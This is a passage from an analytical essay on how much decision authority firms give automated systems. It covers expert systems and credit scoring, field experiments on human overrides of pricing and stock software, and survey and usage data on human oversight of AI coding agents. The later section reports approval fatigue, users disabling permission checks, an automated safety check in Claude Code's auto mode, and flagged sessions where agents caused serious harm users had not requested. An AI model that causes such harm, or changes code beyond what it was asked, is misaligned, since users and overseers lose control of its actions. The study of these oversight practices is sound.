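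The system's apparent autonomy depends on which charges one counts. Suppose the main system settles 950 of 1,000 charges, the Authorizer's Assistant settles 30 and people decide the last 20. People then decide 2% of all charges, but 40% of the 50 that reach the Authorizer's Assistant. A company could report either figure for an AI agent that handles referrals from older software.

Kingston's *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) reports that the Authorizer's Assistant got 96.5% of authorizations right in validation tests, while human authorizers averaged 85%. The program was also much faster on most authorizations. Kingston doesn't explain how the testers decided which authorizations were correct, and the software's vendor was one of his sources. Still, if the gap was close to that size, authorizers who overruled the program on ordinary cases would usually have made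 the decision worse.

Kingston also writes that the program couldn't draw conclusions from the name of the shop, or make allowances for a customer who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. Cases like these are a good reason to keep some authorizers, but not to have them check every charge, as long as the program can tell which cases to refer.

Dr. Dobb's reported in the early 1990s that the American Express system did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates put its savings in the tens of millions of dollars. The company had abandoned its first attempt, an expert system that was too broad and poorly defined.

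The Authorizer's Assistant was still running in 2001. A director at American Express told Hernandez that it had been in production around the clock since late 1988, though the company's 1992 paper dates its full US launch to November 1989. It had more than 3,000 core rules, which the company had never had to rewrite from scratch. Barfus said five people maintained it. Credit policies presumably changed more slowly than Digital's products, although American Express revised its policy several times while the system was in development. Lemonodor's *Authorization Assistance* (2003) quoted one of the system's developers, who said management had asked for a complete reassessment and who expected pressure to rewrite the system in another programming language.

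A later system, the Credit Assistant, gave advice on accounts that the company's statistical models had marked as risky. Its recommendations ranged from checking the account again in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Analysts had needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case, while the Credit Assistant could review the data and give its advice in one. It also kept track of state laws on debt collection, which could permit a procedure in Minnesota but forbid it in Maine.

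Managers could let the Credit Assistant resolve some cases alone when the caseload was unexpectedly high. This is more honest than leaving tired analysts to approve whatever appears on the screen, because a manager chooses which cases go without review. But a surge in cases may come from something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of fraud, which is when old rules are least reliable. A firm would run the same risk if it relaxed an agent's approval limits whenever its reviewers fell behind.

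American Express also planned for maintenance from the start. Programmers from the department that would support the system joined the development team, and their department took over all changes afterwards. But the company's mainframe release schedule still made it hard to change the rules quickly.

American Express has since moved from expert systems to machine learning, but it still uses software to sort cases for people. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at American Express*, the newer models help fraud teams decide which transactions need a human investigation.

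### Credit scores and mortgages

Credit scoring is a much simpler way to automate a loan decision. A simple score might add 30 points for five years in the same job and 20 for owning a home, then subtract 40 for a missed payment. The lender can approve applicants above one cutoff, refuse those below a lower one and send the rest to a loan officer. The lender can automate more of the decisions by moving the two cutoffs closer together, without changing anything else.

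Early advocates of credit-scoring formulas meant them to assist loan officers, not replace them. According to AI Engineer's *AI in Finance*, the economist David Durand examined statistical weights in 1941 as an alternative to intuitive ones, but treated the formulas as supplements to judgement. By the late 1980s, lenders used credit scoring widely. *Development of an expert system for credit card application assessment* (Tamai and Fujita, 1989) presented an expert system that would imitate human reasoning more closely than scoring did. Experts more easily accept a system that imitates their own reasoning, but lenders can test either kind against what borrowers later repaid.

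Durand also warned that borrowers a lender has already approved don't represent everyone who applies. Suppose a bank approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of them default. The bank knows that 5% of approved borrowers default, but it doesn't know how many of the other 200 applicants would have repaid. If its new scoring software rejects the same kinds of people, it may repeat the bank's old mistakes and still look accurate. The bank could check for this by approving a small random sample of applicants who score below the cutoff, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

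This problem is smaller for forecasting software, because a firm usually sees its sales whichever forecast it used. An AI agent that screens suppliers or job applicants would have it, because the firm rarely learns how the rejected ones would have performed. A low rate of known errors is therefore weak evidence for giving the agent more authority.

In the 1990s, mortgage lenders automated much of their underwriting, the decision whether a loan is an acceptable risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 1995, Fannie Mae introduced underwriting software called Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector. A lender entered the details of an application, and the software either indicated that the loan was acceptable or referred it to a human underwriter.

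Mortgage decisions were easier to automate than the size of the loans and the years a default can take would suggest. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had repayment records on very large numbers of old loans, so they could test a scoring rule on borrowers whose outcome they already knew. This partly solved the problem of slow feedback, although Durand's warning still applied. Lenders also had less reason to fear blame if they followed the software's recommendation than if they relied on their own judgement, because the company that supplied the software would also buy the loan and bear much of the loss if it went bad.

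Faster credit decisions sometimes came more from reorganizing work than from software. At IBM's financing arm, a quotation used to involve five business functions and take an average of seven days. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* reports that this fell to six hours, largely because one person now handled the whole deal. The company also used a computer for more than half of its quotations, so someone who compared only the times before and after could easily attribute most of the improvement to the computer.

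### A system that nobody could update

American Express and the mortgage companies had staff to maintain their software, but Mary Kay Cosmetics had nobody who could maintain even its tiny packaging system. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how staff from marketing, research, manufacturing and other departments used to choose packages that wouldn't leak or discolour a product. They held numerous meetings over six weeks or more and often reopened earlier decisions.

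University students built an expert system with just over 40 rules to help the team, and the company paid $11,000 for the production version. At first, the director of package development ran it on a portable computer during team meetings. The team found it could do much of the decision work, so the director began running it alone and the team met only to approve the results. This saved about four weeks per decision, and nobody reported a design flaw in any product developed with the system.

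The committee still had the formal right to decide, but most of the real authority had passed to the software and the director who ran it. Nobody had planned this. The company had commissioned the system to support the committee's decisions, and the committee gave up its meetings after seeing how well the system worked.

Eventually the team needed to add new rules, but nobody at Mary Kay knew how. The company had declined to have an employee trained, hadn't kept up its contact with the university and had barely involved its IT department. The director who had championed the system then left, no one replaced him as its champion, and the staff went back to their old meetings.

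Cost probably wasn't the reason, given what the system had cost to build and how much time it saved. No one was responsible for maintaining it. A study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, summarised by Nurminen and colleagues, seems to conflict with this explanation because it did not find that managerial support affected success. But most of DuPont's systems were very small and had a single developer, and such a system may need little support from management until its developer leaves.

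### Which systems gained authority

These cases differ in more than one way, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single condition. The comparison does suggest which conditions were necessary and which only helped.

| System | Authority it reached | Volume | When errors became visible | Who maintained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizer's Assistant | Decided some referred charges alone | High | In tests, then in unpaid bills | A small permanent team |
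| Mortgage underwriting | Cleared some loans and referred others | High | After years, but old loans allowed testing | The companies buying the loans |
| XCON | Configured orders, with checks at first | 80,000 orders by 1986 | Mostly in the factory | A dedicated group |
| Mary Kay's packaging system | Made most of the choice, with formal approval | Low | As products aged | Nobody |
| Config | Gave advice that few people used | Very low | After the quotation | Its own developers |

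A high volume of decisions helps pay for maintenance. If a system saves $3 per decision and costs $300,000 a year to maintain, it needs 100,000 decisions a year to break even. At 1,000 decisions a year, it would have to save $300 on each. The review-cost rule leaves out this fixed cost, so it makes automation look too attractive for rare decisions. But Mary Kay's system handled few decisions and still seems to have been worth keeping, because it saved weeks of work on each one.

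Whether mistakes could be reversed mattered less than theory predicts. A factory could correct most of XCON's mistakes before delivery, but American Express couldn't easily recover money from a cardholder who didn't pay, and a mortgage company couldn't undo a bad loan. Both lenders could spread their losses over very many cases and estimate the error rate in advance. That protection is weaker when many cases go wrong at the same time, as mortgages do when house prices fall nationwide.

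Maintenance matters more as a system gains authority. Someone who reviews every output may notice and correct a result based on an outdated rule. Without a reviewer, the system keeps applying the rule until the damage becomes visible. A firm that neglects maintenance will therefore have to bring back review, as Mary Kay did, or accept more errors.

AI agents need far fewer handwritten rules than XCON did, and their vendors update the underlying models, which should remove much of the work that overwhelmed the maintainers of expert systems. Firms will still have to keep their own prices, policies and permissions up to date. About a fifth of the problems that Digital's supervisors reported in 1980 came from wrong component data. A more capable program using the same data would have made many of the same mistakes.

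## Experiments on letting people override a system

Several retailers have tested how much they would earn if people couldn't change the system's decisions, which override logs can't show. They accepted overrides in some shops or for some products, blocked them in others, and compared the results. If a firm chooses the two groups at random, any large difference between them should come from the overrides.

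Where researchers couldn't choose the groups at random, they have often used difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between two groups with the gap that would normally exist between them. This is weaker evidence, because the normal gap might have changed anyway.

### Two experiments with spare parts

A US car parts chain used a tool to flag slow-selling products for removal from its stores. The company's buyers could veto a removal, and they rejected more than half of the tool's choices. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compare stores where the company honoured the vetoes with stores where it ignored them. The company randomly chose the stores where it ignored vetoes, and the trial covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How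 Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which are new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline.

The researchers' explanation is that the buyers had information about new parts that the tool lacked. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the tool had the chain's sales history for old parts but almost none for new ones. The manufacturers know how many new parts the dealers are buying, and interviews suggested that the chain's buyers often discussed this with them.

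A firm that knew only the average effect of overrides would abolish them and lose the benefit on new products. If new products earn 10% of the chain's profit, allowing overrides only on them would raise total profit by 2.3% compared with allowing none. Overrides on everything else would have to lower total profit by about 8% to produce the average.

The evidence that overrides helped on new products comes from an experiment that compared the same kind of product in randomly chosen stores. Why they helped is less certain. A veto could only keep a product on the shelf, and a tool that relies on past sales is likely to remove new products too early, so a simple rule against removing them might have achieved much of the gain without any conversations with suppliers. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a theoretical paper, fits either explanation. It finds that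 human limits on an algorithm usually add nothing when the algorithm has plenty of data and a sound model, but can help when the model leaves something out.

The 2025 experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, also at a spare-parts chain, had the opposite average result. Letting merchants change forecasts raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants changed an input, the demand forecast, and an algorithm then worked out the stock, whereas buyers in the earlier experiment overruled the tool's final decision. Changing an input lets people add what they know while the software still does the calculation, which may be why the result reversed. But nobody has randomly assigned merchants to one method or the other, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

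The merchants' knowledge had to be fairly good to help at all, because every adjustment also adds noise. Kesavan and colleagues measure this with a short formula:

change in the variance of forecast errors = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the algorithm's errors

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Here the formula gives 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768, so the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate. If the covariance had been half as large, the result would have been about +296, and the adjustments would have made the forecasts less accurate, even though the merchants knew something useful.

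The 30% of products with the highest gross margin (units sold times profit per unit) accounted for 107% of the net gain in profit, because adjustments to some of the others lost money. Among established products, though, the merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and almost as many (79%) of those with low margins. The chain could have had the whole gain by letting merchants review only the top 30%. This is good experimental evidence for exception handling based on the money at stake.

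### Blocking overrides at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and the resulting price takes effect unless a manager overrides it. Overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised experiments in which the company blocked overrides for some products. The managers who proposed the first round of overrides didn't know about the experiment.

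To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only the worse half of the managers' price overrides. Overrides were ranked by the profit margin that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price, relative to the margin it predicted at its own price. The second experiment covered the whole range of products in eight countries. The table shows how blocking overrides affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

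| Outcome | Worse half of overrides blocked | All overrides blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% is misleading because the starting figure was probably small. At the managers' prices, one half of the products in the first experiment would have lost money overall.

The second result also depended on which overrides were blocked. Blocking those that the software ranked in the better half reduced profit, while blocking the rest may have raised it, though that effect wasn't statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block the overrides that its software predicts will do badly and accept the others.

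Zalando's managers followed fashion closely and could notice a trend before it appeared in the data. But they proposed the same discount for every country, so a manager who was right about a trend could still cut the price in countries where the product was selling well. Overrides on this scale can fail because people don't have time to apply what they know to each case.

The experiments lasted only 15 and 13 days. Blocking a discount raises the margin on each sale immediately, but the cost of unsold stock may not appear until the end of the season. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own managers' mistakes, and the second experiment didn't favour the algorithm.

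### Zara's pilot

Zara's pricing system is a useful case because researchers followed it from a pilot to worldwide use, although none of this research was randomised. During clearance sales, Zara's country managers used to cut the price of anything that seemed unlikely to sell out in time. Caro and Gallien worked with the company on a system that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011).

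A pricing system was tested in Zara's clearance sales for the 2008 autumn–winter season. In Belgium, the system recommended prices for groups 1–12 of the women's clothing, and managers priced groups 13–20 in the old way. In Ireland, the two sets of groups were swapped. Seven other western European countries used the old method for everything. The measure was revenue as a percentage of the stock's value at full price.

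| Where | Groups 1–12 minus groups 13–20 | Difference from the seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Seven other countries | −2.2 points | n/a |
| Belgium, system used for groups 1–12 | +0.5 points | +2.7 points |
| Ireland, system used for groups 13–20 | −4.8 points | −2.6 points |

The Irish figure is negative because the system priced the groups being subtracted. In both countries, the products with recommended prices did better by about 2.6 or 2.7 points, equivalent to nearly 6% more clearance revenue. The groups were reversed between countries, so easier products are unlikely to explain the difference.

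The pricing committee and country managers could reject any recommendation but accepted most. The pilot therefore measured the value of advice that people usually followed. It didn't test how the system would perform alone, or how often managers would follow its recommendations after the pilot.

### What Zara's managers did after the rollout

Zara expected its managers to follow the system because the pilot had gone well and their pay rose with revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that they often didn't. In the clearance sales for autumn–winter 2010, adherence was 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in those with franchises. (They cite a worse case, a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80% of an inventory system's recommendations after a year.)

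Zara's managers mostly deviated by cutting prices too soon. The system's median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%. Managers still seem to have been trying to sell everything, which doesn't always maximise revenue. If a shop with 100 coats can sell 80 at €60 or all of them at €40, it earns €4,800 at the higher price and €4,000 at the lower one.

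The screen's design may have encouraged this. It copied the old reports, which prominently displayed how long the stock would last. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each extra week of stock raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points.

Workload had opposite effects on the two groups. For each additional price to set in a product group, managers of Zara-owned stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for that result is weaker. These estimates are observational, but they account for lasting differences between countries and use a single system, so they test the volume prediction better than the comparison of four British companies.

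The prediction that busy reviewers override less assumes that accepting a recommendation takes less effort than changing it, but at Zara an override could save work. If a manager cut €25 skirts to the price of €20 skirts, company rules required the two to share a price from then on, so the manager had one fewer pricing decision each week. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work could likewise cancel a complicated order to avoid handling the questions that would follow.

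Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also suggest, without direct evidence, that managers of Zara-owned stores, who worked together at headquarters, felt more pressure to prove their worth when they were busy.

### Two changes to the screen

Zara then tried to raise adherence without taking away managers' right to override the system. In 2011 it added the revenue measure from the pilot to the screen, with no detectable effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. After that, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its 46.4% baseline. A manager who doesn't know whether a score of 43 is good can see a problem if the previous year's score was 47.

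The 9.5-point figure is a difference-in-differences estimate that uses Zara-owned stores as the comparison. It is weaker evidence than the pilot's estimate because every country received both changes at once. Managers of Zara-owned stores had also helped design the changes and may have responded to them. If so, the true effect on franchises was larger than estimated.

Franchise managers who had followed the system least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

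Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes, more than three years after the pilot. Zara's revenue measure improved as adherence rose, but that result had no comparison group. A company that pilots an AI agent with its developers nearby could make Zara's mistake of assuming that staff will keep accepting its recommendations after the developers leave.

### Supermarkets and warehouses

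People can also improve on a system when it has the wrong goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The system did not account for the cost of handling deliveries in the store, and the observational analysis suggests that the managers' changes were an improvement. The researchers then wrote a rule based on what the managers did, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers had.

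This complicates the prediction that overrides help only when people have information the system lacks. The managers could see that the system left out a cost, so their overrides could help even without new information about demand. Such overrides should become less common once someone adds the missing cost to the system. If staff keep correcting an AI agent in the same way, their company should consider changing the agent's instructions before concluding that the agent needs a permanent reviewer.

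Other overrides in supermarkets are mistakes. Suppose a shop sells all 40 of its yoghurts by noon, but customers would have bought 60. The system estimates the lost sales and proposes ordering 60, but the manager remembers selling 40 and cuts the order. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that managers reduced 21% of proposed orders when the product had recently run out, compared with 15% otherwise, and that these cuts made another shortage more likely. In a simulation, blocking these cuts reduced shortages with little extra stock.

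Managers also change the timing of orders. In a 2022 field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it didn't.

Alibaba used workers' overrides to adjust its packing software, rather than simply accepting or blocking them. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) reports that packers in its warehouses departed from the software's instructions on 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a bigger box. Some packers knew a better solution, while others found the instructions too complicated. The researchers changed the software to anticipate these switches, then randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. With the new version, the share of targeted packages switched to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

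### Hiring and negotiated prices

Overrides are harder to judge in hiring because the firm never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li partly avoided this problem in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often passed over applicants with better scores hired people who left sooner on average.

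This is an observational study, and the managers who made the most exceptions may have been hiring for jobs that were harder to fill. The researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result is also an average, so some exceptions may have been excellent even though managers as a group don't seem to have been good at choosing when to make them.

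Results on negotiated prices depend heavily on the system people are overriding. In car lending, local salespeople who adjusted headquarters' list prices appear to have increased profits. But Columbia Business School reports that optimising prices for each market, using the same information the lender used for its list, could have raised profits by up to a further 27%. Although that figure comes from a model rather than a trial, it shows how discretion can look valuable mainly because the firm's own prices are crude. Overriding the untuned forecasting software in Britain may have looked valuable for a similar reason.

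People also apply their own knowledge inconsistently. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* describes an aluminium retailer that gave each salesperson price recommendations from a model of that person's own past decisions. Huelden and colleagues report that this raised profits in a field experiment. Much of the gain probably came from applying the salespeople's usual approach more consistently.

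### Aversion and appreciation in the laboratory

Field experiments show how overrides affect profit, but seldom why people make them. Laboratory experiments are better suited to finding out why, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In the best-known example, from *Algorithm Aversion* (2014), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered people a bonus for accurate forecasts and asked them to choose between relying on a statistical model and relying on a human forecaster. Most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human, even when they had also seen the model outperform the human.

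Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output. In the first experiment, 288 participants forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model unchanged or not at all. Some could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and others could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

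People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change it, and they earned more as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference. The researchers conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test and again found that people were more willing to use a model they could adjust. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

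*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also found that participants in a laboratory market used a pricing algorithm more when they could override it. Some participants could hand their pricing to the algorithm for a whole period, while others could use its prices and override them at any time.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from another person. This is easier to reconcile with the work on aversion than it seems, because most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model until they saw it err. The preference Logg and colleagues found was also weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to the choice a planner makes. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people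 did and were less accurate as a result.

Recent reviews suggest that general aversion to AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average resistance to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. At that level, a person judging a human's work would respond more favourably than a person judging an AI's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no resistance. The review covers consumers, who may react differently from employees. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another review, argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for individual treatment. Stock orders could meet both conditions, but a planner who believes every customer is different may see a need for individual treatment.

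### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

Allowing only small changes, the remedy tested in the laboratory, could be a poor choice for a business. If a wholesaler lets planners change an AI agent's orders by up to 10%, the planner who knows about the hotel closures can cut an order of 400 cases only to 360, when the right number is 300. The limit also doesn't stop planners from making small, pointless changes to other orders. In the British forecasting logs, larger changes were more reliable than small ones. Allowing overrides only for products where people's changes have improved results would probably work better, although staff might be less satisfied with it.

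Participants also chose whether to use the model at all. Those who refused never saw its forecasts, so using even a slightly altered model was much better than refusing it. At work, a planner usually sees the system's figure anyway, and the firm can require its use. Letting planners change the figure is therefore less useful as an incentive and could do more harm. The laboratory result still matters for optional tools, which staff can abandon, as the sales representatives did with Config.

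The stakes were low, too. A participant who used the maths-test model unchanged could expect a bonus of about $2. The experiment took 20 minutes, and nobody had to protect a job or reputation, or defend their choices in a weekly meeting. Participants were 22 years old on average. I would therefore rely on the laboratory evidence for how people first react to a system's mistakes, and on the field experiments for whether a firm should let them act on that reaction.

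## Usage data and surveys on AI agents at work

The experiments on overrides tested software that forecasts demand, sets prices or manages stock. Evidence on how much people check AI agents' work comes mainly from surveys and vendors' usage records. The usage records show what people did, though largely in programming. Surveys and interviews cover more kinds of work but depend on people describing their own habits accurately.

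### Anthropic's usage data

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements from Claude Code and from its API, the interface through which other firms connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it sees individual tool calls, such as one database search or one email, and can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same job.

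In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts.

Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied corrections or missing technical context in 32% and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they corrected the agent or supplied missing context in only about 3% of turns.

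Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day, weekends included. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may come from sceptics leaving, and an ordinary employee might loosen control much less.

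The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes, although that threshold had nearly doubled in three months. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. McKinley and colleagues likewise found that people in retail forecasting made smaller changes as the algorithm improved.

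Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper limit. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and in manual checks Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The category is also broad, since a person who typed a request and then left may count as involved, just like one who approved every action. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) were irreversible. These matter most for judging whether agents act alone, but the headline figures don't show how many of them a person approved first.

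People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks don't necessarily carry bigger losses, since a compiler that fails its tests may waste little more than the time spent on it. If they did, people would be checking least where they should check most under the review-cost rule.

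Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single purchase order. The results are therefore a poor guide to agent use in purchasing or customer service, and they cover only one company's models.

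Other developers have published less. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at different kinds of AI research work but not how independently they work. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its own AI research and development, and that no part it measured runs fully autonomously. Few organisations know these agents better or have more reason to use them, so other firms probably don't delegate much more to them.

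Data on what agents can do does not show what people let them do. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research from the UK AI Security Institute in which tools for taking action grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months. Some of those actions may have needed approval. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 32 of 33 people who answered one questionnaire said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question did not cover whether they used those abilities or how closely anyone supervised the agent.

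### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. At the time, the agent asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%. The rate may have risen because users were paying less attention or because newer models were making better requests.

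A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 permission requests are bad. A user who reads every request and rejects those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a user who rejects 30 at random without reading any, and who stops only about one bad request on average. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

Other figures from Anthropic are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, showing that many were willing to object when the question seemed worth their time, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. A test with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic showed them a clearly dangerous command and only 13.6% refused it, although they weren't working on their own code.

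Many users had largely stopped answering the agent's requests. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off, so at least those sessions were not adviser use, despite Claude Code's default settings. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the temptation to skip the checks is understandable.

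Anthropic released "auto mode", in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. Manual approval returns if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Large companies had to opt in at first, and in late October Anthropic was still preparing to switch them over. In less than five months, the product went from requiring approval for each action to a form of exception handling in which software chooses the exceptions.

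Anthropic offers some evidence from real use that auto mode was safer than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often such harm occurs overall in either mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

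### What people who build and use agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 agents in production or pilot use. About 68% of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

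The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of its authority, because what matters is whether someone must approve the result before it takes effect. The interviews are better evidence of who decides. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed medical necessity and identified risks, in that order, and worked on its own only within each task.

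The study also found that 74% of teams had people evaluate at least some of their agents' output, during development or in daily operation. Only 31 teams answered the question, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the output people checked.

Two of the teams interviewed, including the one with the insurance agent, had a second AI model score its confidence in each response. They sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample lets a team estimate how many errors get through without review.

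Other teams limited what their agents could do. One agent investigated faults in computer systems but could only write reports for engineers, and another recommended repairs that engineers then carried out. Only one agent explored freely, in a sandbox where its mistakes couldn't affect live systems. Just over half the agents in the survey served a company's own employees, who could catch errors before they reached a customer.

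Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely from their professional networks, and teams with embarrassing deployments had little reason to take part. The study also predates the models released in 2026. Pan and colleagues suggest that human review may last as a deliberate design choice, but their evidence is equally consistent with teams keeping review only until they have measured their error rates.

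For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, and reviewed the code afterwards. One said of serious engineering work, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

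When these developers sent work back to an agent, they felt they had to review all of the code again, because the agent might have changed something besides the problem it was asked to fix. This gives a tired reviewer a reason to accept code that is nearly right. Some developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found little autonomy in a smaller range of companies. They interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies used AI only to assist engineers, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. People still had to judge the output at all five companies that used agents for whole tasks, and one safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate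 code reviews.

Four of the companies had experimented with more advanced uses than they had put into production. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of checking the agents' work. Automated tests can catch many coding errors, but they can't establish that a program does what its designers intended. Agents also lacked information that was scattered across the company or that the company couldn't send to an outside vendor. Better models would help with some of these problems, but they wouldn't remove confidentiality restrictions.

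A survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, covers large enterprises more broadly. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), it found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions and that about half of agent projects were still trials or pilots. The 69% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 73%, because the first comes from survey answers about decisions and the second from an AI model's classification of tool calls. Dynatrace also benefits if customers think agents need watching.

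### Official surveys and consultancy forecasts

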